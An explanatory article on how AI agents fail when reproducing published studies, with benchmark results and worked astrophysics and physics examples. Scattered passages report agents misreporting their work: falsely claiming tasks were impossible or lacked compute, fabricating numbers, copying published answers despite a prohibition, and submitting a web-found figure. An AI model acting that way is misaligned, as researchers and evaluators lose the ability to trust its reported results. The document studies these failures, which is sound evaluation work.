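# Conceptual errors of AI agents reproducing published scientific results

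## What it takes to reproduce a study, and what counts as a conceptual error

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code interpreter, until it submits a result. In recent years, researchers have given agents published scientific papers and the underlying data and asked them to reproduce the results. Agents can often complete this task without help, but some of the numbers they submit are wrong for a scientific reason. The code runs, but it computes a different quantity from the one in the paper or skips a step that the result depends on.

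A conceptual error is a mistake about what a quantity, method or result means. These errors are troublesome mainly because they tend not to trigger an error message, as running out of memory does. A program that averages the wrong group of patients still prints a plausible average. Papers can also be partly to blame, since authors sometimes leave out choices that their results depend on.

### One attempt, from paper to number

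An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The model writes text, which usually includes a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the output, including any error messages, and the model writes its next step. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

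In a hypothetical study, psychologists ask 100 people how long they sleep. The psychologists exclude 20 who fail an attention check, a question planted to catch people who click without reading. The remaining 80 sleep 7.0 hours a night on average. The agent's task is to recover that average.

The agent gets the text of the paper minus the result, the data file, tools for running code, and a few hours. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used roughly this set-up for astrophysics papers. The agent finds the exclusion rule in the methods section, locates the attention-check column in the data, and writes a short script that drops twenty rows and averages the rest. The script crashes because the agent got the name of the sleep column slightly wrong. It corrects the name, runs the script again and gets 7.0. It submits this number, and a grading program checks whether it matches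 the published value within a tolerance that the test's builders chose.

A trace, also called a "transcript", "trajectory" or "log", is the complete record of what the agent wrote and ran during an attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome using the example of a booking agent. The trace may end with the agent announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. According to the same guide, a test of "an agent" always tests a model and a scaffold together, so the scores reflect both.

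### Rerunning, re-implementing and replicating

Reproducing a study means obtaining its results again from the same data, while replicating it means testing its claim on new data. The economists Dreber and Johannesson (2025) make this distinction in *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* and divide reproduction into three types.

Computational reproducibility is the simplest kind. It means that running the original code on the original data produces the published numbers. Attempts to do this often fail. A working paper by Dreber and Johannesson (2023) describes a 1986 attempt by three economists to reproduce 54 macroeconomics papers. The economists obtained both data and code for nine and reproduced two.

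Dreber and Johannesson use the term "recreate reproducibility" for working without the original code, or without the exact data set it ran on. When the code is missing and someone has to write the analysis from the paper's description, this is more commonly called re-implementation. It is much harder than rerunning the code, because that person has to make every small decision the original code had settled. In the sleep study, they have to work out which column holds the attention check, which value means failure, and what to do with a person who left the question blank. People find this hard too. Dreber and Johannesson cite a team that re-implemented four prominent finance papers, all of which used the same field experiment. Between 0% and 9% of each paper's results stayed statistically significant in the same direction.

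Robustness reproducibility keeps the data but changes the analysis, to see whether the result survives other reasonable choices. A critic of the sleep study might also drop everyone who finished the survey in under two minutes, or report the median. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), a large project of this kind, found that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The other 28% don't count as mistakes by the people doing the checking. The same departure from a paper can be a useful finding in a robustness study and a failure in a re-implementation, where the task is to follow the paper's method. Whether an agent's number is an error therefore depends on which of the two tasks the agent was given.

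Replicating the sleep study would require surveying new people. Dreber and Johannesson call this a direct replication if the design and analysis stay the same and a conceptual one if they change. Replication gives evidence about whether the claim is true of people in general, while reproduction only checks whether the number follows from the data, so a study can pass one test and fail the other. In 2015, a group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies. Of the originals, 97 had reported a significant effect, but only 35 of the repeats found one in the same direction.

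The AI literature uses these words loosely. *ReplicationBench*, despite its name, tests re-implementation on the original data. *From Reproduction to Replication*, by Kim, Wilf and colleagues, likewise uses "replication" to mean rewriting the code from scratch.

### Why researchers test agents on old results

The psychologists already know that their 80 people slept 7.0 hours, so the agent's answer is useful as a check on the agent's work, not as a finding. If the agent had analysed a new survey and reported 6.6 hours, a reader could have caught the mistake only by redoing the work. With a published study, a reader can see the mismatch at once and go back through the trace to find the step where the reasoning went wrong.

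It is less certain how well a good score predicts an agent's ability to do new research. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) claim only that an agent must be able to reproduce existing work before it can do new work. Ye and colleagues go further and say they believe faithful reproduction probably predicts reliability in real research. The first claim is easier to defend because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, reproducing a study does not involve choosing a question or designing an experiment.

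An agent can also copy a published answer. To prevent this, test builders remove the numbers from the paper or, as in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), give the agent only a description of the paper's methods. The published answer may also be wrong. Siegel and colleagues reviewed the results of a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers, and found that only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data were fully reproducible. If an agent's result differs from a number that no human has reproduced, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Test builders therefore usually start from papers that people have already checked.

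### CORE-Bench, from 21% to saturation

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues released in September 2024, was one of the first benchmarks for comparing agents on this kind of work. It has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and agents get the papers' original code. At the easiest of three levels, they also get the output of a successful run and only need to find the answers in it. At the hardest, they have to install the software, work out which command to run, and read the result from the output or a figure. The best agent solved 21% of the tasks at the hardest level.

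In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's builders, published a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the builders' own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. The latter score rose to 95% after the team corrected its grading, which had rejected valid answers on eight tasks, and dropped a task whose data was no longer online.

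*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then audited the hardest level and found errors in 15 tasks, and 20 tasks in which an agent could pick up the answer without reproducing anything. On the repaired version, which has 39 tasks, the top agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. Some models' scores still depended heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the same scaffold in which Opus 4.6 scored 100%.

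So agents can rerun working code, but the scores cannot be generalised to all papers, because Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they had run successfully themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) rightly criticises this as a selection bias, though a task built on irreproducible code would have had no reliable answer to grade against. Nadgir and colleagues had this problem when they tried 20 papers without requiring proof that the code worked. Five of the co-authors took about twice as long alone as with an agent, but without verified answers the team could measure only the time taken, not whether the results were correct.

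Rerunning code also leaves limited room for conceptual error, because the authors made most of the scientific decisions when they wrote it. In a re-implementation, the agent has to make those decisions itself.

### Five ways to get 6.6

Suppose the agent reproducing the sleep study submits 6.6 hours. That is the average over all 100 people, including the twenty who failed the attention check and slept only 5.0 hours on average.

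The cause could be a conceptual error. The agent may have read the exclusion rule as a remark about data quality and averaged everyone on purpose, when the rule defines the group that the average describes. The cause could equally be a technical failure, meaning a sound plan that fails in execution. The agent may have written a filter to drop everyone with a 0 on the attention check, but the filter looks for the number zero and the file stores its zeros as text, so the filter drops nobody. Technical failures often produce error messages, but this one, like the conceptual error, produces none.

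The agent may have given up early. For example, the attention-check answers are in a second file in an old format, and after one failed attempt to open it, the agent averages the rows it already has and submits with hours left to work. Or the agent may have fabricated the answer, meaning it submitted a number that the stated procedure did not produce. For example, the psychologists' introduction cites an earlier survey with an average of 6.6 hours, and the agent submits that figure as its own result without running anything. Giving up and fabrication often occur together, since an agent that has stopped trying still has to submit an answer.

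In the last version, the agent acts reasonably. The psychologists wrote that they computed the average "after exclusions" but did not state the exclusion rule. The agent finds a column recording whether each person completed the questionnaire and decides to exclude those who did not, but everyone did, so it excludes no one. This is underspecification, a paper's failure to state a choice that its result depends on. Kohler and colleagues describe a real case in which a paper reported an F-statistic, a common test quantity, without specifying which of several kinds it was.

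The grading program marks 6.6 wrong each time, but the errors need very different fixes. A better file reader would help one of these agents but not the one that misread the rule. To find the cause, someone has to read the trace and, for underspecification, the paper as well, ideally next to the original code. The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for this reading. When Nadgir and colleagues asked agents how sure they were of their answers, the average was 32% on runs that succeeded 93% of the time, and the agents were no surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones.

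An agent can also answer correctly without reproducing the result. One CORE-Bench question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which a popular plotting library assigns colours.

Real failures are also messier than the sleep study, because one cause can lead to another. Nadgir and colleagues describe a task that asked for a particular accuracy score from a drug-data analysis. GPT-5.4, in CORE-Agent, computed all four scores in the comparison but submitted the wrong one, which looks like a conceptual error. For Opus 4.5, in Claude Code, a technical failure led to a change of method. It could not install a software package, so it wrote its own version of the analysis, which used different data preparation and produced a wrong number. On another task, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of broken links, so it searched the web for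 the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition. The same model in Codex CLI ran the code, traced a crash to an overlong file path, fixed it and passed.

Of 56 failures, the largest group was "wrong metric or computation", with 18 cases, followed by 17 timeouts, 7 attempts that ended without an answer and 6 failures to install software. This category includes more than conceptual errors, and the counts are approximate because a language model sorted the failures. Fourteen of the 18 cases came from CORE-Agent, which suggests that mistakes that look like poor scientific understanding depend partly on the software around the model. Agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that abandoned it and wrote their own. The gap was about as wide on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, which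 suggests that task difficulty isn't the main reason for it.

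## Two astrophysics papers: mixed-up gas components and the wrong measure of evidence

Astrophysicists do most of their work on computers and often publish their full data, so their papers are convenient for testing re-implementation. In October 2025, Ye and colleagues released ReplicationBench, a benchmark made from such papers, and asked the papers' authors to read some of the agents' attempts. The authors' notes on two attempts show how working code can produce the wrong science. In one, the agent mixed up two bodies of gas in the same galaxies, and in the other, it replaced a statistical formula with a common approximation and got a different answer.

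### How the benchmark works

The first version of ReplicationBench has 19 peer-reviewed papers and 107 tasks, and the revised version has 20 papers and 111 tasks. Ye and colleagues wrote the tasks with the papers' authors, who also supplied their source code to show that the results were reproducible. The main computations had to finish within six hours on an ordinary workstation with one graphics card.

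Most tasks require specific numbers. An easy one is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). A harder one is to find the three masses at which black-hole mergers peak, with an uncertainty range for each. The authors rated every task from 1 (a few minutes) to 9 (several weeks) by how long it would take another expert. The average was 4.1.

As in the sleep study, the agent works from the text and the data without the original code. It gets no figures and has six hours for the whole paper. The paper's authors chose a tolerance for each number, and the agent solves a task only if every number in it is within its tolerance. The instructions say that reasoning will count too, but the score depends only on the final numbers.

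Ye and colleagues masked the published answers using a language model, which went through each manuscript in paragraph-sized pieces and replaced the relevant numbers with a placeholder. A model then searched the masked text for leaks. This cost less than $5 per paper.

### Scores, guesses and copied answers

In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average score, 19.3%, which fits the "under 20%" in the abstract. In the revised version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest, about 22%. The table gives the first version's results in per cent. "Guessed" is the share of answers a model got right without any tools for running code, and "unmasked" is its score when the answers were left in the manuscript.

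| Model | Score | Tasks completed | Right, of those completed | Guessed | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 93.3 | 24.9 | 8.1 | 27.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.3 | 93.9 | 20.6 | 5.4 | 16.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13.6 | 68.7 | 18.7 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | 50.5 | 21.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.0 | 58.2 | 16.4 | 8.0 | 11.1 |

The models' scores differ partly because some attempted more of the work than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about half as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it completed only half of its tasks and was nearly as accurate on those. Still, no model got more than a quarter of its completed tasks right.

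Ye and colleagues used the guessing test to check for memorisation, since a model may have seen these papers in training and could then submit the published value without reproducing anything. They removed the tools for running code and required a best guess for every task. The models guessed right less than 9% of the time, but their scores in the real test were also low. The two figures are the same for o4-mini, so its results give little reason to think that its computations added anything. This doesn't prove that o4-mini guessed in the real test, where the instructions told agents to leave an answer blank if they could not compute it. A right guess also need not come from memory, since a model that knows some physics can sometimes guess a value within the tolerance.

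Copying can affect scores much more. In the revised version, one model's score rose from 19% to 46% when the answers were left in the text. In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose only from 19% to 28%, and three of the other four models did slightly worse with the answers left in. The instructions called using quoted values cheating and forbade it in capital letters. Agents that copied anyway often did so after several failed attempts at the computation, so without masking, some of the highest scores would have gone to agents that had given up on it.

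### Three kinds of failure

Ye and colleagues used the authors' comments to distinguish three main ways the agents failed. One is a lack of persistence. Agents often stopped early, wrongly claiming that they lacked computing power or that the task was impossible. On average, o3 used about ten minutes of its six hours.

Another is technical failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not write a script that processed a large set of simulation files within the time and memory limits. Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck in a loop, calling its Python tool more than ten times without giving it any code to run.

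Ye and colleagues call the remaining kind "procedural errors". These include conceptual errors, such as applying the wrong correction to a quantity, and cases where the agent simplified the paper's method. The two can be hard to tell apart, and a technical problem can lead to either. In one attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet selected stars by position and ended up with none. It flagged a possible mistake in its distances, tried several repairs, and then switched to a simpler method that was wrong. The two attempts below are the ones Ye and colleagues present as conceptual failures.

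### Two kinds of gas, one dust correction

Hydrogen gas in a galaxy glows at a few fixed wavelengths, which astronomers call emission lines. Motion shifts the wavelength slightly, so gas with a wide range of speeds produces a wider line than gas with a narrow range. If a galaxy contains both, the line looks like a narrow peak on top of a low, broad bump.

In *Not so windy after all*, Baron, Netzer and colleagues (2024) studied such lines in five galaxies to find out whether the broad bump comes from wind that the black hole at a galaxy's centre drives outwards. To separate the two bodies of gas, they fitted each line with two bell curves, one narrow and one broad, and worked out the properties of each component separately. In three of the five galaxies, the broad component did not look like a wind from the black hole.

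ReplicationBench has five tasks from this paper, with an average difficulty of only 2.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first fitted two curves to the red hydrogen line (Hα) and the blue-green one (Hβ), a step that the author who annotated the attempt judged relatively successful. When the broad component was too weak to count as detected, the agent's code set a label, "has_broad", to false.

The next task was to estimate how much dust lies in front of each component. Dust dims blue light more than red, so it raises the ratio of Hα to Hβ above the value of 2.85 that Baron and colleagues assume for dust-free gas. They convert the ratio into a measure of reddening, E(B−V), in magnitudes, the astronomers' logarithmic unit of brightness:

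E(B−V) = 2.33 × log₁₀(ratio / 2.85)

The agent used this equation correctly but gave it the wrong input. The task required the two-curve fits that the agent had just made. Instead, it wrote new code that fitted each line with a single curve, filed the result under "narrow", and set "has_broad" to false for every spectrum. In the first task, false had meant that the agent looked for a broad component and did not find one, but here the agent had not looked. When the code then tried to compute the reddening of the broad component, it found no spectra marked as having one and produced an empty list without an error message.

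In the last of the five tasks, the agent had to use its results to calculate the outflow rate of the broad-component gas. It took the brightness, speed and extent of the gas from the original two-curve fits, but the dust correction and density from the single-curve fits, so the resulting rate describes neither the broad-component gas nor the gas measured by the single-curve fits.

Suppose that the ratio of Hα to Hβ is 6.0 in the narrow component and 4.0 in the broad one. The equation gives a reddening of 0.75 magnitudes for the narrow component and 0.34 for the broad one. Under the dust law that Baron and colleagues use, each magnitude of reddening dims Hα by about 2.5 magnitudes, so the observed brightness must be multiplied by 5.7 for the narrow gas and 2.2 for the broad gas. An agent that applies the narrow correction to the broad gas overestimates the broad gas's brightness by a factor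 of 2.6. The mass of the gas is proportional to its corrected brightness, and the outflow rate is proportional to the mass, so both are also 2.6 times too high.

The density adds a second error, because the estimated mass is inversely proportional to it. Baron and colleagues report the dust and density of each component. The last column of this table uses their values to estimate roughly how the outflow rate changes if the narrow component's dust and density replace the broad component's. Densities are in electrons per cubic centimetre.

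| Galaxy | Reddening, narrow / broad | Density, narrow / broad | Outflow rate changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| J022912 (inner region) | 0.90 / 0.86 | 130 / 340 | 2.9 |
| J080427 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 300 / 40 | 0.11 |
| J112023 (inner region) | 0.70 / 0.33 | 150 / 200 | 3.1 |
| J020022 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 100 / 140 | 3.1 |
| J111943 | 0.62 / 0.75 | 140 / 640 | 3.4 |

Some of these values are very uncertain (the density of 640 has an error of 460), and the agent's error would have been somewhat different, since a single curve fitted to the whole line blends the two components. But the exact factors matter less than the fact that the errors go in both directions. Four of the rates come out about three times too high and one nine times too low, so no single correction would fix them all. J080427, which has the largest published outflow rate of the five, would end up with about the smallest.

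The mix-up would also undermine the paper's argument. Baron and colleagues use the dust in front of the broad component to help locate the gas. In a wind from the centre, for example, the galaxy's disc should hide more of the far side than the near side. Someone who never measures the broad component's dust cannot make this comparison.

The code for the last task seems to contain another mistake, which the annotations do not mention. It multiplies the mass of the gas by the square root of the outflow's size. At a given temperature, the mass of glowing gas depends only on its brightness and density, so the size should not appear in the formula.

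It is unclear why the agent abandoned its earlier fits. It had already made them, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. It may have lost track of them, or chosen the single curve because it was simpler. Either way, an agent that understood what the paper was about should have noticed that it was reporting no broad component in a study of the broad component.

### The wrong measure of evidence

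The other attempt, by o3, is harder to judge. It concerns the calibration of radio receivers used to search for a faint signal from hydrogen around the time the first stars formed. The receiver adds its own noise, which researchers measure by replacing the antenna with sources of known temperature. *Bayesian noise wave calibration for 21-cm global experiments* (Roque, Handley and Razavi-Ghods, 2020) describes the receiver with five quantities that vary with radio frequency, and models each as a polynomial in frequency.

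The number of terms in each polynomial is hard to choose. A polynomial with too few terms misses real variation in the receiver, while one with too many fits random noise and could even absorb part of the signal from the early universe. EDGES, an experiment that reported such a signal in 2018, used the same number of terms for every polynomial. Roque and colleagues instead chose the number from the data, using a quantity called the Bayesian evidence.

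The evidence for a model is the probability it assigned to the observed data before anyone saw them. A model with adjustable coefficients makes a different prediction for each setting, so its evidence is the average of the probabilities from all settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was beforehand (the prior). A model that fits the data well at its best setting can still have low evidence if most of its other settings fit badly.

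The evidence penalises complexity through this averaging. Suppose an added coefficient could equally well take any of 100 values, and only one fits the data. The average probability of the data is then a hundredth of the probability at the best value, so the coefficient raises the evidence only if its best value makes the data more than 100 times as probable as they were without it. As terms are added to a polynomial, the evidence usually climbs steeply while they capture real variation, then declines slowly once they stop helping. The annotation's term for this shape is "Occam's cliff", after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

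Averaging over all settings is often too hard to do exactly. Roque and colleagues chose a form of prior for which it has an exact solution. In logarithms, with 0 marking values before the data and 1 marking values after, their formula is:

ln(evidence) = a₀ ln b₀ − a₁ ln b₁ + ln Γ(a₁) − ln Γ(a₀) + ½ ln |V₁| − ½ ln |V₀| − (N/2) ln 2π

Here N is the number of measurements, a and b describe what is known about the noise, Γ is the gamma function (an extension of the factorial), and V describes how widely the coefficients may vary. The evidence depends mainly on two parts of the formula. The value of b₁ grows when the model fits badly, which lowers the evidence. The two terms with V penalize complexity by comparing the range of plausible coefficients before and after the data. A coefficient with a wide range beforehand and a narrow one afterwards lowers the evidence a lot, because most of the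 values the model allowed turned out to be wrong.

The agent computed this instead:

−0.5 N ln(RSS/N) − 0.5 M ln N

M is the number of coefficients, and RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total of the squared differences between the model and the data. Apart from a factor of −2 and a constant, this is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard approximation used when the exact evidence is hard to calculate. The agent put "bic" in the name of its function, so it probably knew it was using a substitute.

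With many measurements and a vague prior, the two formulas treat a bad fit in nearly the same way, but their penalties for each coefficient differ. The agent's formula, the BIC, subtracts ½ ln N for every coefficient and ignores the prior. In the exact formula, the penalty depends on how much the data narrowed each coefficient's range. If the measurements carry no information about a coefficient, its range stays the same and the exact penalty is zero, but the BIC still subtracts ½ ln N.

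This explains why the agent's curve had the right shape but peaked in the wrong place. Any formula that increases with a better fit and subtracts a penalty for each coefficient will rise steeply and then fall slowly as terms are added. The peak comes where the next term would improve the fit by less than its penalty, so its position depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose there are 400 measurements and a fourth term would improve the fit by 4.5 on the logarithmic scale. The BIC subtracts 3.0 for the extra term (half the logarithm of 400), so it favours four terms. If the prior is wide and the exact penalty is 5, the evidence favours three.

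Another objection in the annotation is that the agent used RSS instead of the root mean squared error, the typical size of a difference between model and data. If the agent submitted RSS as its measure of spread, that number was wrong. But this does not explain the misplaced peak, because RSS/N is the square of the root mean squared error and so carries the same information in the agent's formula. The different penalty is the more likely cause.

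The annotator was fairly generous about this mistake, writing that the agent had "correctly replicated the 'spirit' of the task", which was not trivial. Many statisticians would accept the BIC in a study that only needed a rough ranking of models. Here, though, the purpose was to choose the right number of terms, and using the BIC instead of the exact formula saved only a few lines of code. The task description did not explain how to compute the evidence, but the paper given to the agent includes the full equation, so the mistake was not due to underspecification.

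### What the authors' ratings show

Ten authors rated attempts to reproduce their own papers, each judging three models. They gave up to five points for "intent interpretation", or how well the agent understood the goal and what it needed to reach it, and up to five for "quality of execution", covering both reasoning and code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 4.26 for intent and 3.39 for execution. The gap was much smaller for o3 (3.25 and 3.03) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.08 and 2.81).

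The ratings are weak evidence that agents understand the science and merely fail to carry it out. Only one model had a large gap between its intent and execution ratings. With ten authors and three models, there were roughly thirty attempts, and each author rated the paper on which agents had scored highest, so the ratings probably overstate the agents' ability. The categories also don't cleanly separate understanding from execution. An agent can earn points for intent by recognizing that a task is about the outflow rate of the broad component, then lose points for execution because it misunderstands which dust correction belongs in the calculation, even though that is a conceptual error.

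Ye and colleagues found no sign of cheating in 80% of the attempts they rated. About 10% raised minor concerns, such as an unexplained jump in the reasoning, and about 10% looked strongly suspicious, including some with fabricated results. They report no guessing or cheating in their final runs, after they improved the masking and instructions, so the suspicious attempts presumably came from earlier runs.

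Fabrication is also easier to detect than conceptual error. Ye and colleagues found that a language model with suitable instructions could readily spot agents that were guessing, but they make no such claim about conceptual errors. Someone outside the field could easily miss both of the errors described above. The agent's code uses the right dust equation, and it is not unusual for a galaxy to lack a detectable broad component. The evidence curve has the shape one would expect from a textbook. Without published numbers to check against, a reviewer could catch the dust error only by knowing that the broad component was detected in an earlier step, and the evidence error only by comparing the agent's formula with the one in the paper.

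### Have newer models overtaken these results?

The agents in ReplicationBench ran on models from 2025, and there seem to be no published scores for the models of late 2026. The old scores may not hold for these newer models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a test run only once describes only the models of its time, and that tests repeated on later models show large gains. The top score on MLE-bench, a test built from machine-learning contests, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026.

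The nearest substitute is *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce papers from several disciplines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, earning 59% of the available credit on average, but it passed 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of 93 tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was close behind. These scores are not directly comparable with those from ReplicationBench, which gives no credit for a partly correct task, but they suggest that newer agents complete much more of a paper while still rarely getting all of it right.

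*FrontierPhysics* (2026) has 56 tasks drawn from the research of 42 physicists, and agents have to plan and carry out a project instead of following a published method. No combination of model and scaffold passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. Reviewers who read the traces attributed the failures mainly to unrigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, and less to gaps in physics knowledge or trouble running the code. The two older errors fit that description quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the right equation for dust, and o3 had the right principle that the evidence should penalise complexity, but neither checked whether its numbers and formulas were the ones the paper's question required.

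## Thirty physics papers: methods described correctly and computed wrongly

The agents in ReplicationBench mostly started from data files, but many other physics papers have none. Physicists write down equations for a laser pulse or an atomic nucleus, solve them on a computer, and publish the resulting curves. To reproduce such a paper, an agent has to build the simulation itself, and even a faulty simulation will produce curves. In March 2026, physicists at Peking University released PRBench, a benchmark of 30 such papers from 11 subfields. The best agent scored 78% for understanding the methods and 21% for the accuracy of its data, and no agent fully reproduced any paper.

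### How PRBench scores an attempt

More than 20 research groups chose the papers and reproduced each one themselves, which gave them reference code and data. They looked for papers with 5 to 10 figures or tables to check, a self-contained description of the method, and computations that finish within a few hours. Each agent received an instruction and the paper, including its images, and had to write the algorithms from scratch without access to the reference data. Each agent attempted every task three times.

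A language model then compares the attempt with the reference and grades it on methodology (5% of the total), correctness of the code (30%), accuracy of the data (60%) and completeness (5%). For the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, the total is:

0.05 × 78 + 0.30 × 43 + 0.60 × 21 + 0.05 × 92 = 3.9 + 12.9 + 12.6 + 4.6 = 34

The other agents all ran in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. Scores are in per cent.

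| Agent | Methodology | Code | Data | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 78 | 43 | 21 | 92 | 34 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 72 | 36 | 16 | 90 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62 | 22 | 11 | 81 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63 | 19 | 9 | 84 | 18.5 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 56 | 16 | 10 | 86 | 18.0 |
| GLM-5 | 51 | 19 | 11 | 67 | 17.9 |

GLM-5 earned a third of its total score from methodology and completeness, which together make up a tenth of the weight. PRBench also has an end-to-end criterion, which requires a score above 0.9 on every dimension of a task. None of the six agents met it on any task.

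### Four wrong calculations

One task comes from lattice quantum chromodynamics, in which physicists calculate how quarks behave by replacing space and time with a grid of points. The program needs a value for the quark mass. The paper uses the mass directly, but most current software uses a "hopping parameter", κ, which sets how readily a quark moves from one grid point to the next. In a widely used version of the theory, κ = 1/(2m + 8), where m is the mass in grid units, so an agent can use either quantity if it converts between them consistently.

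But the paper also used k for the string tension, the energy per unit length needed to pull two quarks apart. The agent read k as κ, the hopping parameter. A hopping parameter is a setting of the simulation, whereas a string tension is normally one of its results, so the agent's program mixed two incompatible descriptions.

The second task concerns the atomic nucleus. Each proton or neutron moves in an average force field created by all the others, so the field and the particles' motion depend on each other. In the Skyrme-Hartree-Fock method, the physicist guesses a field, calculates how the particles move in it, works out the field that those particles would create, and repeats until the field stops changing.

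The agent skipped this loop and solved a simpler equation in a fixed field. It got the total binding energy and the size of the nucleus roughly right, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts (MeV), and the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. For scale, the average particle in a nucleus is bound by about 8 MeV.

The third task is about lasers that pull electrons out of atoms. A strong laser field thins the barrier that holds an electron in place, so the electron can tunnel through it. The probability of tunnelling depends very steeply on the field. For hydrogen, the main factor is exp(−2/(3F)), where F is the field strength in atomic units, so halving F from 0.06 to 0.03 makes tunnelling about 67,000 times less likely. The agent described the equations for the electrons' paths correctly, but its code reversed the threshold condition for tunnelling, and the simulation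 left out the main routes by which electrons escape.

In the fourth task, the agent had to shape a very short laser pulse. An inverse Fourier transform converts a description of the pulse by frequency into its brightness over time. Standard software for this requires lists with zero at the start instead of in the middle, and the command fftshift converts between the two orders. The agent left out this command before the transform. Its pulse peaked 500 femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second) too early instead of at time zero, so the brightness was practically zero throughout the window the task asked for.

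### Misconception or slip

| Task | What went wrong | Likely kind of error | A check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarks on a grid | String tension read as hopping parameter | Conceptual | Compare units: κ is a pure number, string tension is energy per length |
| Nucleus | Fixed field instead of a self-consistent one | Conceptual, or a knowing shortcut | Work out the field the particles create and compare it with the assumed one |
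| Electrons and lasers | Inverted threshold | Slip, possibly conceptual | Weaken the laser and see whether fewer electrons escape |
| Laser pulse | Missing reordering | Slip | Compare the energy in the spectrum with the energy in the window |

The missing reordering is the clearest slip, since one extra command would move the pulse back to zero. That might not fix everything, because the agent also overestimated the numbers that describe how the pulse's frequency drifts, by factors of 20 and 62. In another task, an agent left a factor of i, the square root of −1, out of one term, and every value in the result became "not a number", the marker for an undefined quantity. The misread k is the clearest conceptual error, because more careful coding would not correct an agent's mistake about what the letter means.

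The inverted threshold is harder to classify. The agent's written analysis had the right equations, which suggests a slip. But someone who understands tunnelling expects strong fields to free the most electrons, and would probably have been surprised by the output. So the error may have begun as a slip and reached the final submission because the agent did not know what to expect. The classification of the nucleus case depends on whether the agent knew it was simplifying, which only the trace could show, if the agent wrote down its reasons.

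Tools seem to help much more with calculation errors than with conceptual ones. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to work out what follows from changing a condition in a published theory, first without help and then with tools for algebra and for looking things up. Across 209 pairs of answers, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors stayed at a similar level.

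### Filling gaps with the usual choice

The agent that switched to κ was following current practice in the field. PRBench found that when a paper leaves something unspecified or follows an older convention, agents tend to use whatever is most common in their training data without checking whether it fits the paper. o3's use of the BIC in the radio-receiver task looks similar.

Using common choices is often reasonable because they usually work, but it fails when a result is sensitive to the choice. Newton's method for solving x² = 2, for example, converges equally well to 1.41 or −1.41, depending on where it starts. Many physics simulations also have several solutions, and an agent that uses a generic starting point may reach one that the paper's authors did not intend.

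*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on unpublished problems in theoretical physics and found related mistakes. One problem required the agent to adapt a published calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. With web access, the agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without web access, these two and a third agent calculated the lengths of curves where the problem called for the areas of surfaces. The two are the same in three-dimensional spacetime, so the agents may have been recalling that simpler, more familiar case.

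Claude Opus 5.5 made a subtler mistake on another problem. It took its starting data from a related paper instead of using the data the problem specified. It did not do this when it had no web access. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance, but it suggests that access to a paper can sometimes cause an error.

Some failures stem from what the papers leave out. PRBench excluded papers that omit essential details, yet it still lists unstated numerical choices among the causes of failure. Either the screening missed some omissions, or physicists consider such details too ordinary to write down.

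Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*. They had eight agent configurations reproduce a result from each of 60 papers in computational quantum physics. They then compared the attempts with each other and with any released code, and asked experts to review the conflicts. They found a problem with the paper itself in 18 of the 60 cases.

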